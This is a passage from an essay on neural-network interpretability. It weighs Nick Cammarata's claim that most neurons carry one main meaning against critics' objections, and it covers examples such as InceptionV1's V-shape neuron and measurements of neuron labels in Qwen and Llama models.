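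Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that they gave up on neurons too soon. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and had helped make the original case that neurons were hard to understand.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, his 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A pole is one end of a neuron's range, since some neurons can go strongly negative as well as strongly positive.)

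Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, warns against reading these figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. The models, tools and standards for success all differ. Even the two figures for GPT-2 XL come from different methods. The sample of 500 keeps random error to about four percentage points, but a stricter definition of "one main meaning" could lower the figure by much more.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, meaning they respond to unrelated things. He also worries that explaining some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, since the neuron may do something quite different in combination with others.

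A harsher critic, Chris Potts at Stanford, considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The summary also quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on what counts as "one thing", such as whether to count closely related idioms in two languages together. He doesn't think the choice matters much, and it may not for his main purpose, which is to show that networks don't pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. But it matters a great deal for the question of level, because "one thing" could mean dogs, labradors or animals.

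Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published better measurements in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by a team that includes Cammarata. They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

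The 95% is good evidence that the descriptions contain real information, but random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron responds to labradors and its description is just "animals". If half of the test passages are about labradors, and one in fifty of the rest is about another animal, the judge will be right 99% of the time even though the label is two levels too broad. Passages about poodles and cats would better test whether the label is at the right level.

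Some support comes from outside Goodfire. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model as SAE latents. This removes one reason for preferring latents, but it doesn't show that either neurons or latents are the parts the network uses to represent things.

### Fox faces, car fronts and V shapes

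The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, the image classifier in which SAEs divided curves by orientation. The neuron fires for the faces of foxes and cats and for the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that these are separate features that can each activate the neuron. Cammarata re-examined the images and decided that the neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times describes the new reading as "pointy objects" and reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Rounded shapes lower its activation.

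Replacing the disjunction with a single natural property follows the preference Lewis describes. "V shape" is a simpler candidate than "fox face, cat face or car front", and V-shaped things resemble one another in a way that the listed items otherwise don't.

But some contents are disjunctive, such as that of "jade", and we would get them wrong if we always preferred the neater reading. To find out whether the neuron detects V shapes, we need images for which the two readings predict different responses.

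| Image | If it detects fox faces, cat faces or car fronts | If it detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Fox face | Fires | Fires |
| V-shaped flame | Doesn't fire | Fires |
| Flat-fronted van | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| Snail's shell | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |

According to IBTimes UK, the neuron reacts to V-shaped flames. This is strong evidence for the new reading, as are the pool tables. The dobermann is less helpful because, although it counts against "animal face or car front", it is neither a fox nor a cat, so both readings in the table allow the neuron to ignore it. A flat-fronted van or a cat photographed from an angle that hides any V would be a better test. If the neuron fired for these, it would be responding to cars and cats rather than to V shapes.

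If flames and pool tables were added to the disjunction, it would fit all the images so far, and its length would be the only objection to it. The argument needs Lewis's preference for natural properties only here. More images would soon make that preference unnecessary, because the list would have to grow to include each new V-shaped thing that "V shape" already covers.

The older interpretation also had some evidence. AISafety.info's description includes cat legs, which also need explaining under the new reading. *Features*, a chapter from an online introduction to the subject, reports that researchers tested whether the neuron detected something like "curvedness" and found that snakes and ferrets didn't activate it. That result fits the new reading well, since snakes and ferrets are rounded, and shows only that the researchers had tried the wrong common property.

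A comment on the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a neuron that tracks entropy. It would activate more when a system got warmer, and also when two gases mixed. To a person without the concept of entropy, the neuron would seem to have two unrelated meanings. An interpretation that looks disjunctive to us may therefore correspond to a natural property that we haven't thought of.

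It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and find a single meaning where there is none, because a clever person with enough time can find something in common between almost any two sets of images. We could measure how often this happens by mixing the top images of two randomly chosen neurons and asking the same people or AI tools to find a single meaning. If they succeeded for half of these mixtures, their success with 70% of real neurons would be much less impressive.

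The network's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on which description people find neater. If the neuron detects V shapes, most of its input should come from earlier neurons that respond to slanted edges, and the same connections should make it fire for foxes and for cars. If it detects cars or cats, it should have one set of connections from detectors for eyes and fur, and another from detectors for headlights and grilles. In later layers, a V-shape neuron should contribute to detecting anything that has a V in it, while a car-or-cat neuron would be useful only if later neurons could work out which was present.

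Cammarata uses this kind of evidence against another famous example, in which a car feature in InceptionV1 appeared to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Researchers, including Cammarata, had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination, but he now reports that none do.

The common property is easier to verify in some language-model neurons. Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata on a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some base64 strings and some Bengali. When he decoded the base64 and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words. A vague label could not have produced this match, because the decoding has only one correct answer.

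Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found another case by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about password-cracking software and on one about the Gospels. It makes the word "John" more likely in both, for the program John the Ripper in the first and the Gospel writer in the second. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer, but it could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

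Other neurons seem to have no single property of this kind. Cammarata describes one that first detected "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" as well, and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation. Each step makes sense, but the first and last strings have little in common. The training history explains why one neuron responds to all three strings, but they still don't form a natural class, so the best label may be a list. If a neuron like this counts as having one meaning, Nanda is right that the standard is loose.

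### The level of a neuron

If neurons are the network's units, then the network has a fixed number of units. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones had coarser neurons. A small version might have a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. This looks very much like feature splitting. The important difference is that a researcher can change the size of an SAE without changing the network, but can't do the same with the number of neurons.

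Neurons may not be a complete set of units, though. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered, and split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features. If the network uses curves at the missing orientations, some of its features must be combinations of neurons, and we again need a way to decide which combinations count as features.

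The number of neurons also doesn't determine how general each one's content is. One language-model neuron in Cammarata's essay responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. As with the Golden Gate latent, the right label seems to depend on how much weight we give to weak activations.

Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model generally makes little use of weak activations, which is a reason to judge the neuron mainly by its strong ones and so prefer "the Titanic" to "voyages". But the figure is an average over the whole model, and the same test on this neuron could give a different result. If removing its weak activations made the model noticeably worse at predicting text about other ships, the broader label would be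 better.
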